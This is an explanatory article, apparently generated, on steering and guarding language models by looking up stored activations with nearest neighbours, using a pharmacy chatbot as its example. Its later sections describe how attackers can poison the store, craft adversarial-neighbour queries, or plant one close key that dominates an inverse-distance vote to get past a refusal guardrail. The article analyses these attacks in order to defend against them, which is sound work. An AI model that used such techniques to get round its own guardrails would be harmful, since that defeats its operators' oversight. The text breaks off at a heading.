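# Controlling Language Models at Runtime by Looking Up Stored Activations

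## What is stored, how it is looked up and where it acts

To predict the next word, a language model computes many intermediate vectors, called activations, which it normally discards. Some control methods store a portion of them. An operator first runs the model on example texts, records activations, and attaches to each one the word that came next, a label, or a correction to apply. When the model later processes a new text, a program compares its current activations with the stored ones and finds the closest matches. The program can then use the data attached to those matches to change the next word, alter the model's activations, or decide whether the model answers at all.

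These methods leave the model's weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged. They are nonparametric, meaning that they use stored examples at runtime as well as the weights. An operator who dislikes some behaviour can look up which examples led to it and add or delete a few without a training run. But stored examples affect the model even when they fit the situation badly or were inserted by an attacker.

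A pharmacy chain might use a chat model for customer service. The model should help with deliveries and refunds but must not give medical advice. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* that such advice might be harmful in some situations but is essential in others, such as a medical chatbot, so the rule is specific to this deployment. The topic of a question also isn't enough to determine whether the rule applies, since a question about tablets may concern a refund or a dose.

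### Tokens, layers and activations

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all language models today are transformers, and *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how a transformer processes a token. The network converts the token into a vector and passes it through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Part of that computation, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so in a sentence about a pond, the vector for "bank" comes to represent the edge of the water rather than a financial institution.

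The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) tested two small open models. One of them, Qwen3.5-4B, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 2,560 numbers. A language model converts the last layer's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. The model uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

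Activations are worth searching because texts that call for similar continuations tend to produce similar vectors, even when they share few words.

### One lookup, step by step

The operator first builds the store, which papers also call a datastore, bank, codebook or memory. To do this, the operator runs each example through the frozen model and records the activation at a chosen layer, often the last token's, because attention can give it information from the whole text. This activation is the key, and the value is whatever the lookup should return, such as the label "allowed" or "medical". A key and its value make one entry.

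When a customer writes, the same model processes the message, and the activation at the same layer and position becomes the query. The program measures how far the query lies from the keys and takes the k nearest entries, the k nearest neighbours (kNN). Two measures of distance dominate. For a query $q$ and a key $h_i$, they are

$$d_{\text{Euclidean}} = \|q - h_i\|, \qquad d_{\text{cosine}} = 1 - \frac{q \cdot h_i}{\|q\|\,\|h_i\|}.$$

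Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points. Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The choice can matter. The following example uses a small store of invented activations, each made up of two numbers. Suppose a customer asks "My tablets came two days late, should I double the dose?" and the model's activation is (2, 3).

| Stored message | Label | Key | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
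|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my parcel? | allowed | (4, 1) | 2.83 | 0.260 |
| Can I return an opened box? | allowed | (2, 1) | 2.00 | 0.132 |
| How many of these can I take a day? | medical | (1, 3) | 1.00 | 0.035 |
| Is this safe with ibuprofen? | medical | (3, 6) | 3.16 | 0.008 |

With k = 3, Euclidean distance returns one medical entry and two allowed ones, so a plain majority lets the question through. Cosine distance returns two medical entries and one allowed one. The ibuprofen key points in almost exactly the same direction as the query but is nearly twice as long, so it ranks last by Euclidean distance and first by cosine distance. If the operator first scales every vector to length one, both measures rank the entries identically, because then $\|q - h_i\|^2 = 2\,d_{\text{cosine}}$.

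Many systems weight the vote by closeness. In the scheme that Ronchetti describes, each neighbour has weight $w_i = 1/d_i$ and a label $y_i$ of 0 or 1, and the score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

On the toy store, this gives 0.95 for "medical" with cosine distance and 0.54 with Euclidean distance. In the Euclidean case, the one close medical entry just outweighs the two allowed ones.

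Raw activations usually need some preparation before lookup works, because they share large components whatever the text is about, and these can hide the differences that matter. Jumle (2026) found in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* that, without a correction, the keys of unrelated situations were nearly as similar as the keys of related ones. A common correction is to subtract the average key from every vector and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation across the store. The stored examples then serve both as possible neighbours and as the basis for measuring distance, so distances may be misleading for a long message if the stored messages are short.

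The program can check every key in a store of a hundred entries. For millions of entries, it groups the keys into clusters beforehand and searches only the clusters whose centres are nearest the query. This is much faster but sometimes misses the true nearest neighbour.

The last step is the gate, a rule that determines whether, or how strongly, to apply what the lookup returned. A gate is needed because a search for the three nearest entries always returns three, however distant, even for an unrelated question such as a customer asking about parking. Jumle's gate opens only when the best match scores above a threshold, which he sets at the 95th percentile of match scores for ordinary, unrelated prompts. Other gates vary the strength of the effect instead.

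### Where the result acts

The most direct place to intervene is the list of next-word probabilities. Here the value in each entry is a word. The pharmacy chain could fill its store with replies that its own staff wrote, one entry for each word, with the activation just before that word as the key. The neighbours' words, weighted by closeness, form a second probability distribution, and the system mixes it with the model's own:

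$$p(w) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{model}}(w) + \lambda\,p_{\text{store}}(w).$$

Suppose the model has written "In that case you should" and gives "take" a probability of 0.6 and "ask" 0.1. Among the neighbours, "ask" has a probability of 0.8 and "take" has 0. With λ = 0.5, "ask" rises to 0.45 and "take" falls to 0.30. The reply is now more likely to refer the customer to a pharmacist, but a 0.30 chance of starting a forbidden kind of sentence is still high. Unless λ is 1, mixing can make a word less likely but cannot exclude it.

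A system that intervenes earlier changes the activation itself. The stored value is then a steering vector $v$, which the system adds to the activation $h$ at some layer, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. For the pharmacy, $v$ might point from the activations of replies that answer a dosage question towards those of replies that refer the customer elsewhere. Later layers work with the altered activation, so the change can affect the wording of the whole reply rather than just one token. The effect is also harder to predict, because a stored vector of 2,560 numbers, unlike a stored word, has no obvious meaning. Lee and colleagues warn that too large an $\alpha$ can make the text incoherent, while too small a one may do nothing.

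The lookup can set the sign or strength of the steering instead of supplying the vector. K-CAST, the method in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025), always uses the same vector and adds or subtracts it according to the majority label among the neighbours. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes a gate that works with any steering method. If steering would move an activation from $h$ to $\tilde{h}$, the gated result is $h + g(\tilde{h} - h)$, so $g = 0$ leaves the activation unchanged and $g = 1$ applies the steering in full. The system computes $g$ once, from the distance between the activation at the end of the prompt and stored examples of undesired activations, and uses it for the whole reply.

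The last intervention is a decision about the whole request. The entries carry labels, and the vote produces a score, such as the 0.95 above, which the system compares with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the customer gets a fixed sentence with the pharmacist's telephone number, and the model writes nothing. This is the easiest of the three interventions to check, and its mistakes are the easiest to see. For example, a customer with a lost parcel gets the pharmacist's number, or a dosage question reaches the model as usual. The system can also use the same score to switch steering on.

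### What it resembles

The pharmacy could instead retrieve text. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and pastes the best passages into the prompt. This is hard to beat for facts. Jumle attributes this to attention, which works out what each new question needs from a fact in the prompt, whereas a stored vector is a fixed average that the system adds in the same form every time. Opening hours therefore belong in the prompt. The case for text is less clear for behaviour. Text takes up space in the prompt, and Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Procedural Memory* that models sometimes understand a retrieved instruction but still fail to act on it.

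Engineers also store activations purely to save time. *A Survey on Neural Network Language Models* (2019) distinguishes caches that change a model's predictions from caches that leave its behaviour unchanged and keep states and outputs in a table for reuse when the same history recurs. Attention also has queries, keys and values, which can be confused with those used to look up stored activations. The network computes attention's queries, keys and values from the tokens in its current context, using matrices learned in training, whereas the keys in a store come from earlier examples that somebody chose to record.

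A trained classifier can also block medical questions. According to Ronchetti, most guardrails in production are classifiers of this kind, built as separate language models, typically with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and fine-tuned on labelled examples. A lighter variant, the probe, is a small classifier that reads the main model's activations. Both use the examples to set their weights during training. If the chain decides next month that advice on sunscreen is acceptable, it has to collect new examples and train the classifier again, whereas with a store it can relabel some entries.

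Steering can also work without a store. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the simplest recipe, which subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of a contrasting prompt, and a common refinement, which averages such differences over many pairs. The system then adds this one vector whatever the input, which is a serious drawback for a rule with a condition in it. Lee and colleagues report that a fixed refusal vector makes models refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones, so the customer with the lost parcel would get a refusal as well. They therefore add a second vector, aggregated from examples of the condition, which the system compares with the current activation before it steers. *IDEEA* (2026) selects among several steering directions, in one version by finding the nearest cluster of examples. Valentino and colleagues keep every example separate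 because, they argue, averaging loses information. For example, questions about doses and questions about rashes may well produce activations in quite different regions, and their average could resemble neither.

### From the neural cache to stores of steering vectors

The idea is older than transformers. In 1988 Roland Kuhn proposed a cache model for speech recognition, which raised the probability of words that had occurred recently. The observation behind it is simple. "Tiger" makes up 2.8% of the words on Wikipedia's page about tigers and 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, replaced the word count with a lookup. Their neural cache stores each recent activation $h_i$ as a key and the word $w_i$ that followed it as the value, and scores a candidate word $w$ by

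$$p_{\text{cache}}(w) \propto \sum_i \mathbb{1}[w = w_i]\,\exp(\theta\, h^{\top} h_i),$$

where $h$ is the current activation and the indicator is 1 for entries whose word is $w$ and 0 for the rest. The parameter θ sets how strongly close matches count for more than distant ones. At θ = 0 every entry counts the same and the formula reduces to a count of recent words. The system then mixes this distribution with the model's own by means of λ, as above, and nothing needs training.

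The cache improved predictions substantially for little extra computation. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the actual next word, and lower is better. On the WikiText-2 benchmark, a cache of 100 entries lowered perplexity from 99.3 to 81.6, and one of 2,000 entries lowered it to 68.9. The same paper gives early evidence that a cache can also make predictions worse, from an experiment on guessing the last word of passages from novels. The cache cut perplexity from 4,088 to 138 on a set where the last word had already appeared in more than 83% of passages, but raised it from 94 to 129 on a control set where it had appeared in only 14%. The best λ differed between the two sets, and the paper suggests letting the current activation determine λ, which amounts to a gate.

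In *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017) stopped discarding old entries and let the store grow to millions, which they searched approximately using 4,096 clusters. A model trained on news from 2007 had a perplexity of 268.8 on news from 2011. A cache of recent words and activations lowered this only to 265.2, while the unbounded cache lowered it to 214.3. The kNN-LM of Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), described in *Generalization through Memorization*, applied the same lookup to a transformer and filled the store from a training corpus instead of the text at hand. Methods from 2025 and 2026 store other kinds of values. In *Dynamic Steering With Episodic Memory For Large Language Models*, Do, Tran and colleagues (2025) stored steering vectors and looked them up by combining similarity between activations with ordinary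 word matching. Zhao and colleagues stored pairs of activations from an agent's better and worse attempts at past tasks, and found relevant tasks with a text retriever. In *kNNGuard*, Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026) stored labelled prompts to decide what to block.

### What the evidence has to settle

Before relying on stored activations, the pharmacy chain would want to know whether looking them up works better than using a fixed vector or a small classifier learned from the same examples. It would also want to know what a stored activation can carry, since it may preserve a general tendency towards caution but not a precise rule.

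Support is how well the stored examples cover the region where a query falls. A hundred short English messages may offer little support for a customer's three-page complaint or a message in Polish. This difference between the stored examples and the inputs in use is a distribution shift, and the gate has to detect it.

Some inputs will be hostile. If the store grows from past conversations, an attacker can try to poison it by adding entries that skew later lookups in their favour. An attacker with no access to the store can still try to word a dosage question so that its activation lands among those of refund questions and the lookup returns a refund entry, known as an adversarial neighbour. How many entries or attempts would either attack take?

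The claim that errors are easy to correct also needs testing. Deleting an entry removes its influence, but many near-duplicates may remain and have the same effect, and someone first has to work out which entries caused the bad reply.

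## What mathematical results establish about nearest-neighbour rules

In theorems about nearest-neighbour lookup, keys are points and labels are random draws. The theorems apply to stored activations, as to any other data, if their assumptions hold. Some of these assumptions are reasonable for activations, but others fail in ordinary use.

### The error rate of a very large store

Suppose that staff at the pharmacy chain label messages "medical" or "allowed", and that among messages with activation $x$ a share $\eta(x)$ are medical. The best possible rule picks the likelier label at every $x$. It still makes mistakes wherever $\eta(x)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, because messages with the same activation then have different labels. Its average error rate is the Bayes error, $R^*$. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, as the store grows without limit, copying the label of the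 single nearest entry gives an error rate of at most

$$2R^*(1-R^*).$$

This bound holds because in a huge store the nearest entry lies almost exactly at the query. Its label and the query's correct label are then two independent draws with the same probability $\eta$, so they differ with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$. The best rule's error at that point is the smaller of $\eta$ and $1-\eta$, and averaging over all queries gives the bound. If the best rule is wrong 5% of the time, the nearest neighbour is wrong at most 9.5% of the time. Using more neighbours improves accuracy, and *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) recounts that accuracy converges to that of the best rule if the number of neighbours, k, grows without limit while becoming a vanishing fraction of the store.

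Cover and Hart assumed that entries and queries come from the same distribution and that staff label both in the same way. Their bound depends on $R^*$, the lowest error of any rule that uses only the activation at the chosen layer. If that layer doesn't separate refund questions about tablets from dosage questions, $R^*$ is high and adding entries won't lower it.

The bound also doesn't give the number of entries needed, which depends heavily on dimension. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018) gives a rate which implies that if $\eta$ changes at a bounded rate from point to point, the worst-case excess over the Bayes error shrinks like $n^{-1/(2+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of entries and $d$ is the dimension of the region that the activations occupy. Halving this excess takes $2^{2+d}$ times as many entries, which is 4,096 times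 as many for $d = 10$. The dimension $d$ may be far below the 2,560 numbers in each activation, but knowing the architecture isn't enough to determine it.

### Distances in high dimensions

If each coordinate of two points is an independent standard normal draw, the distance between them in $m$ dimensions averages about $\sqrt{2m}$, while its standard deviation stays near 1. In 2,560 dimensions the average is 71.6, and distances typically differ from it by little more than 1%. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with 10,000 simulated distances in 300 dimensions, most of which were near 25 and none below 20. A little noise can therefore easily change which entry is nearest to a query.

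Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, proved that this concentration of distances occurs well beyond the case of independent coordinates, and found it in as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. They measured it by the relative contrast, $(D_{\max}-D_{\min})/D_{\min}$, where $D_{\max}$ and $D_{\min}$ are the distances from a query to the farthest and nearest points. In terms of a typical distance $D$, the contrast vanishes as the dimension grows if

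$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\mathbb{E}[D]^2} \to 0.$$

Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful*, proved the converse, which is more useful for activations because it identifies when the problem does not arise. The spread of distances has to stay in proportion to their average. This may well happen if a few factors, such as topic and language, each shift hundreds of coordinates together.

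The nearest neighbours can also be correct when contrast is low. Suppose two groups of activations have standard normal noise in 2,560 dimensions and their centres are 20 apart. A query is on average 71.6 from keys in its own group and 74.3 from keys in the other, a difference of under 4%. Yet a random key from its own group is closer than a random key from the other group about 98% of the time, because the noise in the comparison is smaller than the difference. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) gives a more general version, with cases in which the expected contrast converges to zero but the nearest neighbour of a noisy observation is still very likely to be the correct one.

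Measurements on real activations fall between these extremes. Nielsen and colleagues took 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections and measured the distances between the last-layer activations of their final tokens in five language models. In all five, the distances stayed above zero but spread more widely than in the simulation. For Pythia on a collection of books, every distance exceeded 15 and only two were below 20. An operator should therefore expect weights based on $1/d$ to be nearly equal for most neighbours, though this doesn't show that lookup fails. In the two-group example, a key at the average distance in the right group gets only 4% more weight than one at the average distance in the wrong group.

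### Entries that turn up everywhere

High dimensions also make a few points, called hubs, appear in a great many nearest-neighbour lists, while many others appear in almost none. This effect is easier to observe in a store than the previous one. Let $N_k(x)$ be the number of points that have $x$ among their k nearest neighbours. Its average is always k, but Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) showed in *Hubs in Space* that the counts become very uneven as dimension rises. For 10,000 random points with normal coordinates and k = 5, the skewness of the counts, which is zero when they are symmetric around their average, rose from 0.118 in 3 dimensions to 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100.

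This happens because a key slightly closer to the data's centre than most has an advantage with every query. If the centre is at the origin, the squared distance between a query $q$ and a key $h$ is $\|q\|^2 + \|h\|^2 - 2q\cdot h$, and a key closer to the centre has a smaller $\|h\|^2$. In high dimensions this advantage can outweigh the differences in $q \cdot h$ that reflect actual similarity.

Hubness doesn't arise in all high-dimensional data. Radovanović and colleagues found an exception with cosine distance and normally distributed data, where scaling every vector to the same length removes the advantage that would otherwise produce hubs. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) therefore overstates this when it describes hubness as a generic result of high-dimensional geometry rather than of any specific distribution. Radovanović and colleagues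 also found that hubness rose with dimension across 50 real data sets (a rank correlation of 0.62), but less steeply than in random data.

Language models produce hubs. Nielsen and colleagues called a passage a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. The table gives their results for one of the collections, a varied sample of web and other text.

| Model | Hubs, Euclidean | Most lists for one passage | Hubs, vectors scaled to length one | Most lists for one passage |
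|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 292 | 2,723 | 201 | 596 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 404 | 887 | 156 | 455 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85 | 279 | 34 | 164 |
| OLMo-7B | 41 | 220 | 41 | 220 |

The hubs were mostly unrelated in meaning to the passages that had them as neighbours. Scaling the vectors helped a lot in some models but not at all in OLMo. A store of a hundred short messages at a middle layer may behave differently, but calculating the count $N_k$ takes little compute for any store.

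If a hub in the pharmacy's store has the label "medical", it can push many harmless questions towards refusal. If it holds a steering vector, the system adds that vector in situations it was not meant for. Other entries are almost never retrieved, so an operator may add a correction and see no change. An attacker might also try to insert an entry that becomes a hub. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs do not arise if a lookup returns everything within a fixed radius instead of the nearest k. Some queries then get no neighbours at all, and a gate can respond to an empty result by not intervening.

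A popular neighbour isn't always a mistake, though. A language model chooses its next word by comparing an activation with a vector for every word in its vocabulary, and Nielsen and colleagues found hubs among these vectors too. The hubs were common words such as "the" and "and". Pythia's top guess was right 39% of the time when it was a hub and 28% when it was not. So a store whose values are next words may correctly return common words often.

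### When the queries differ from the store

Cover and Hart's assumption that entries and queries come from one distribution is the first to fail in practice. Kpotufe and Martinet replace it with a weaker one, called covariate shift. The stored examples come from a distribution $P$ and the queries from another distribution $Q$, but $\eta$ is the same in both, so that a given activation calls for the same label wherever it occurs. They measure the mismatch by a transfer exponent $\gamma$, the smallest number for which

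$$P(B(x,r)) \;\ge\; C\,Q(B(x,r))\left(\frac{r}{\Delta}\right)^{\gamma}$$

holds for some positive constant $C$, for practically every query $x$ and for every radius $r$ up to $\Delta$, the diameter of the space. $B(x,r)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, and $P$ and $Q$ give the share of each distribution inside it. The condition limits how quickly the stored examples may thin out, relative to the queries, as one looks closer and closer around a query.

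If no region's share of the queries exceeds a fixed multiple of its share of the store, $\gamma$ is 0. If some queries fall where the store's source never produces examples, $\gamma$ is infinite. When the stored messages range over a $d_P$-dimensional region and the queries over a $d_Q$-dimensional part of it, $\gamma$ is $d_P - d_Q$, so varied examples can support narrow use. Swapping the store and the queries in this case makes $\gamma$ infinite, so a store of short refund questions is a poor basis for answering other questions.

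The main result converts old examples into equivalent new ones. With $n_P$ entries from the old distribution and $n_Q$ from the distribution in use, the worst-case excess error depends on

$$n_P^{\,d_0/(d_0+\gamma/\alpha)} + n_Q, \qquad d_0 = 2 + d/\alpha,$$

up to constant factors, where $\alpha$ describes how smoothly $\eta$ varies. This is the version for queries that cover their region fairly evenly. Take $d = 6$ and $\alpha = 1$, so that $d_0 = 8$. A million old entries are worth about a million new ones if $\gamma = 0$, ten thousand if $\gamma = 4$ and one thousand if $\gamma = 8$. At $\gamma = \infty$ they are worth about one. Kpotufe and Martinet proved that kNN achieves this rate with a suitable k and that no classifier can beat it in the worst case, even one that knows $P$ and $Q$ exactly. Collecting unlabelled messages therefore doesn't improve the rate, and neither does replacing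 the lookup with a trained probe, though a probe may still do better on a particular distribution.

Nobody knows $\gamma$ for a given store, but the paper adapts a procedure that works without it. The operator pools the labelled entries with new, unlabelled messages and looks at the 2k nearest neighbours of each new message. If at least k of them are labelled, the new message doesn't need a label. Otherwise a person labels it and adds it to the store. In the pharmacy this would direct staff to label the Polish messages and the long complaints, if their activations lie apart from the rest.

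The assumption about $\eta$ is the weak point. If the chain decides that advice on sunscreen is acceptable, the correct label changes but the activations do not. Old entries on sunscreen then give the wrong label even when they match perfectly. The bounds gain an extra term for the disagreement between old and new labels, and adding more old entries can't remove it.

### An optimal gate

Instead of improving the store, a system can ignore it where support is poor. Biau and Boyer, in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, derive the best rule for choosing between a model's own prediction and the shares of each label among the k neighbours. They give each query a trust weight

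$$w(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\!\left(-\|x-h_{(j)}\|^2\right),$$

where $h_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th nearest key. The weight is near 1 when the neighbours are close and near 0 when they are far away. Let $\ell_{\text{model}}$ and $\ell_{\text{store}}$ be the cross-entropies of the two predictions, meaning the average of minus the logarithm of the probability each gives to the correct answer. The optimal gate uses the store exactly when

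$$\ell_{\text{store}}(x) + \zeta\,(1-w(x)) < \ell_{\text{model}}(x).$$

The constant $\zeta$ sets the penalty for distant neighbours. Suppose $\zeta = 1.16$, the model loss is 1.2 and the store loss is 0.5. At $w = 0.9$, the left side is 0.62, which is below the model loss, so the gate uses the store. At $w = 0.3$, the left side is 1.31, which is above the model loss, so the gate uses the model.

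The rule is optimal if the true probabilities are known. Both cross-entropies depend on these probabilities, so a running system has to estimate them. When predicting the next word, thirteen neighbours contain at most thirteen different words, so they give probability zero to many words that could correctly follow. This makes $\ell_{\text{store}}$ infinite, so an all-or-nothing gate would hardly ever choose the store. Biau and Boyer also allow a gate between 0 and 1, which avoids this problem by mixing the two predictions.

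The experiment replaced the language model with a simple classifier of handwritten digits, trained on partly random labels. The gated system was right on 95.4% of test images, against 94.4% for the store alone and 93.3% for the classifier alone. Adding noise that moved the queries away from the store made all three much worse, but at one noise level the gated system still reached 44%, against 39% and 32% for the other two.

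They also prove that, for a query outside the store's support, the weight $w(x)$ converges to $\exp(-\delta^2)$ as entries accumulate, where $\delta$ is the distance from the query to the nearest region that the store's source covers. More entries of the same kind don't raise this limit. Without a gate, the neighbours' labels settle on whatever is typical at the edge of that region, so the lookup may return a unanimous answer that fits the edge but not the query.

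The weight has two limits when applied to activations. First, it is useful only if the distances are suitably scaled. The distances that Nielsen and colleagues measured for Pythia were all above 15, so the weight would be below $e^{-225}$ for every query and the penalty would never vary. Biau and Boyer scaled their vectors to length one. Second, the weight depends only on the keys. Wrong labels don't lower it, so a poisoned entry close to the query leaves the gate open.

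### How far a query must move

An attacker who can't alter the store can still try to move the query. Let $a$ be the nearest key to a query $x$, and $b$ another key. Expanding the squares gives

$$d(x,b)^2 - d(x,a)^2 = 2x\cdot(a-b) + \|b\|^2 - \|a\|^2,$$

which is positive while $a$ is nearer and zero where the two are equally far. It is linear in $x$, and it falls fastest when $x$ moves in the direction from $a$ to $b$, by $2\|a-b\|$ for each unit of movement. The shortest move that makes $b$ as near as $a$ therefore has length

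$$\rho_{ab} = \frac{d(x,b)^2 - d(x,a)^2}{2\|a-b\|}.$$

If the distances are 3 and 5 and the keys are 8 apart, $\rho_{ab} = (25-9)/16 = 1$. The query then lies on the line between the keys, 1 unit from the midpoint. In the toy store of four messages, the query (2, 3) is nearest to the medical entry at (1, 3). The smallest $\rho_{ab}$ for an allowed entry is 0.67, for the returns question at (2, 1), so with k = 1 moving the query less than 0.67 cannot change the label.

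In high dimensions, this radius is small compared with the distances themselves. If one key is at distance 71.6, another is at 72.6, and the two are 71.6 apart, a move of about 1 in the right direction is enough to change which is nearer. A random move in 2,560 dimensions has only about a fiftieth of its length along any given direction. Lookup between two particular keys can therefore be fairly stable under random noise but still vulnerable to someone who chooses the direction.

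The radius applies to activations, so it does not directly guarantee anything about wording. An attacker changes words, and the network turns the new words into a new activation through many nonlinear layers. Adding "not" may move the activation much further than rewriting a whole paragraph does. A guarantee about text would also require a limit on how far any permitted rewrite can move the activation. The radius can also understate robustness, because there may be no text whose activation is the point just across the boundary. If the system centres or rescales activations before lookup, the radius applies to the transformed vectors.

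Wang and colleagues studied this kind of radius, defining the robustness radius of a classifier at $x$ as the distance to the nearest point with a different predicted label. They proved that, for any fixed k, the radius shrinks to zero as the store grows wherever $\eta(x)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, if $\eta$ is continuous there and the data have a density. With enough entries, even a tiny ball around the query contains some spot where the k nearest entries all have the less common label. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule can therefore reach 90.5% accuracy, as in the example with $R^* = 5\%$, and still have almost no robustness wherever labels are uncertain. The label might be uncertain for a message such as "My tablets came two days late, should I double the dose?" because staff might disagree about it.

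Robustness approaches that of the best possible rule if k grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{d\,n\log n}$. Wang and colleagues consider this too large for practical use, and it is impractical for activations. With $d = 2{,}560$ and a million entries, the formula gives about 188,000 neighbours before constant factors. With ten thousand entries, it gives more neighbours than the store contains. They propose pruning the store instead. Their method keeps entries whose labels agree confidently with everything nearby, removes others until no two entries with opposite labels lie within a chosen distance, and uses the single nearest neighbour among those that remain. In the pharmacy's store, this would delete some of the borderline messages that staff most wanted to cover.

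### How many poisoned entries a vote can survive

Against changes to the store itself, a plain majority vote has an exact guarantee. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved that if the leading label has $s_a$ votes and the runner-up $s_b$, the result cannot change as long as the attacker has inserted, deleted or altered at most

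$$\left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b + t}{2} \right\rceil - 1$$

entries, where $t$ is 1 if ties go to the leading label and 0 otherwise. One hostile entry can do no more than take a vote from the leader and give one to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two.

Suppose that k = 13 and the vote is 11 to 2 for "medical" over "allowed". Each "allowed" entry that an attacker inserts among the nearest 13 pushes out the farthest of them, which at worst is a medical one. After four such insertions the vote is at worst 7 to 6, so the message still counts as medical, but after five it can be 6 to 7. If the entries pushed out include the two original "allowed" ones, the attacker needs more than five insertions, so five is the minimum.

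The guarantee holds for any keys and labels the attacker chooses and for any distance measure. It depends on k, not on the size of the store, so six hostile entries cannot overturn a unanimous vote of 13 whether the store holds a hundred entries or a million. Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 in their tests on images. Smaller values gave higher accuracy without an attack, but certified accuracy then fell faster as poisoned entries increased. On one image set, with 500 poisoned examples, using the activations of a pretrained network as keys improved certified accuracy by 43.0%.

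For that test they assumed that nobody had poisoned the network. The same condition applies to a language model that computes keys. Activation stores add the condition that hostile entries must not change the distances between the query and the clean entries. If the system recomputes the average and standard deviation from the whole store after every addition, one extreme entry can rearrange all the neighbours, and the count of votes no longer limits the damage. Computing those numbers once, from a trusted set, avoids this. Approximate search needs similar care, because new entries could change which clusters it examines. The certificate preserves the original answer even if that answer was wrong.

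The argument fails for inverse-distance weights, which kNNGuard uses. An entry at distance 0.01 has weight $1/0.01 = 100$. Twelve entries at distance 0.7 have a combined weight of $12/0.7 = 17.1$, so the single entry gets $100/117.1$, or about 85% of the vote. Since $1/d$ has no upper limit, an attacker who can put a key close enough to the query needs only one entry, however many legitimate neighbours have a different label. Someone who knows the model and can predict the message word for word can compute such a key by running the message through the model.

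Capping the weights restores a guarantee. If no weight may exceed $M$, changing one entry takes at most $M$ from the leading label and adds at most $M$ to the other. If the leading label is ahead by a total weight of $G$, the result stays the same as long as fewer than $G/(2M)$ entries are changed. A cap of 2 treats every distance under 0.5 as 0.5, which cuts the vote share of the entry at distance 0.01 from 85% to about 10%. Thirteen unanimous neighbours at distance 0.7 have a total weight of 18.6, so with this cap their result is guaranteed against up to four hostile entries, compared with six in an unweighted vote.

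The cap has to suit the distances in the store. If legitimate neighbours typically lie at distance 20, each has a weight of 0.05, and thirteen of them together weigh 0.65. One adversarial entry with a weight capped at 2 still easily outweighs them. A cap near 0.05 would restore most of the protection, but it would also treat a nearly exact match as little better than an ordinary neighbour.

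## Benchmark tests of lookup that changes next-word probabilities

The guarantees above apply to a single vote on a label. A system that changes next-word probabilities searches its store again for every token it generates, so small errors can build up over a reply. Most of the evidence on this comes from tests of kNN-LM, which Khandelwal and colleagues introduced.

### How kNN-LM predicts a word

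An operator builds the store by running the frozen model once over a corpus and saving an entry at each position. The sentence "Take the tablets with food" gives one entry with the value "tablets" and a key computed from "Take the", another with the value "with" and a key computed from "Take the tablets", and so on. A corpus of 103 million tokens therefore gives about 103 million entries.

For a text $x$ with activation $f(x)$, the program finds the k nearest entries, $\mathcal{N}$, and applies a softmax to their negative distances, so that closer entries get exponentially more weight:

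$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{(h_i, w_i) \in \mathcal{N}} \mathbb{1}[w_i = y]\, e^{-d(h_i, f(x))}}{\sum_{(h_i, w_i) \in \mathcal{N}} e^{-d(h_i, f(x))}}.$$

It then mixes this distribution with the model's own, $p_{\text{LM}}$, weighting the neighbours' distribution by λ and the model's by 1 − λ.

Suppose there are three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 3. The first and third have the value "pharmacist" and the second has "doctor". Their weights are $e^{-1} = 0.368$, $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and $e^{-3} = 0.050$, which add up to 0.553. "Pharmacist" gets (0.368 + 0.050)/0.553 = 0.755 of the neighbour distribution. If the model gave "pharmacist" a probability of 0.10 and λ is 0.25, its final probability is 0.25 × 0.755 + 0.75 × 0.10, or about 0.26. A word that is not the value of any neighbour keeps three quarters of its original probability.

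The result depends on how the distances are scaled. Khandelwal and colleagues squared them, which in this example would raise the share of "pharmacist" to 0.953 because the nearest entry would then outweigh the rest. Later systems often divide the distances by a temperature. With unsquared distances and a temperature of 10, the share falls to 0.668, close to the two-thirds that simply counting neighbours would give.

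### The original results

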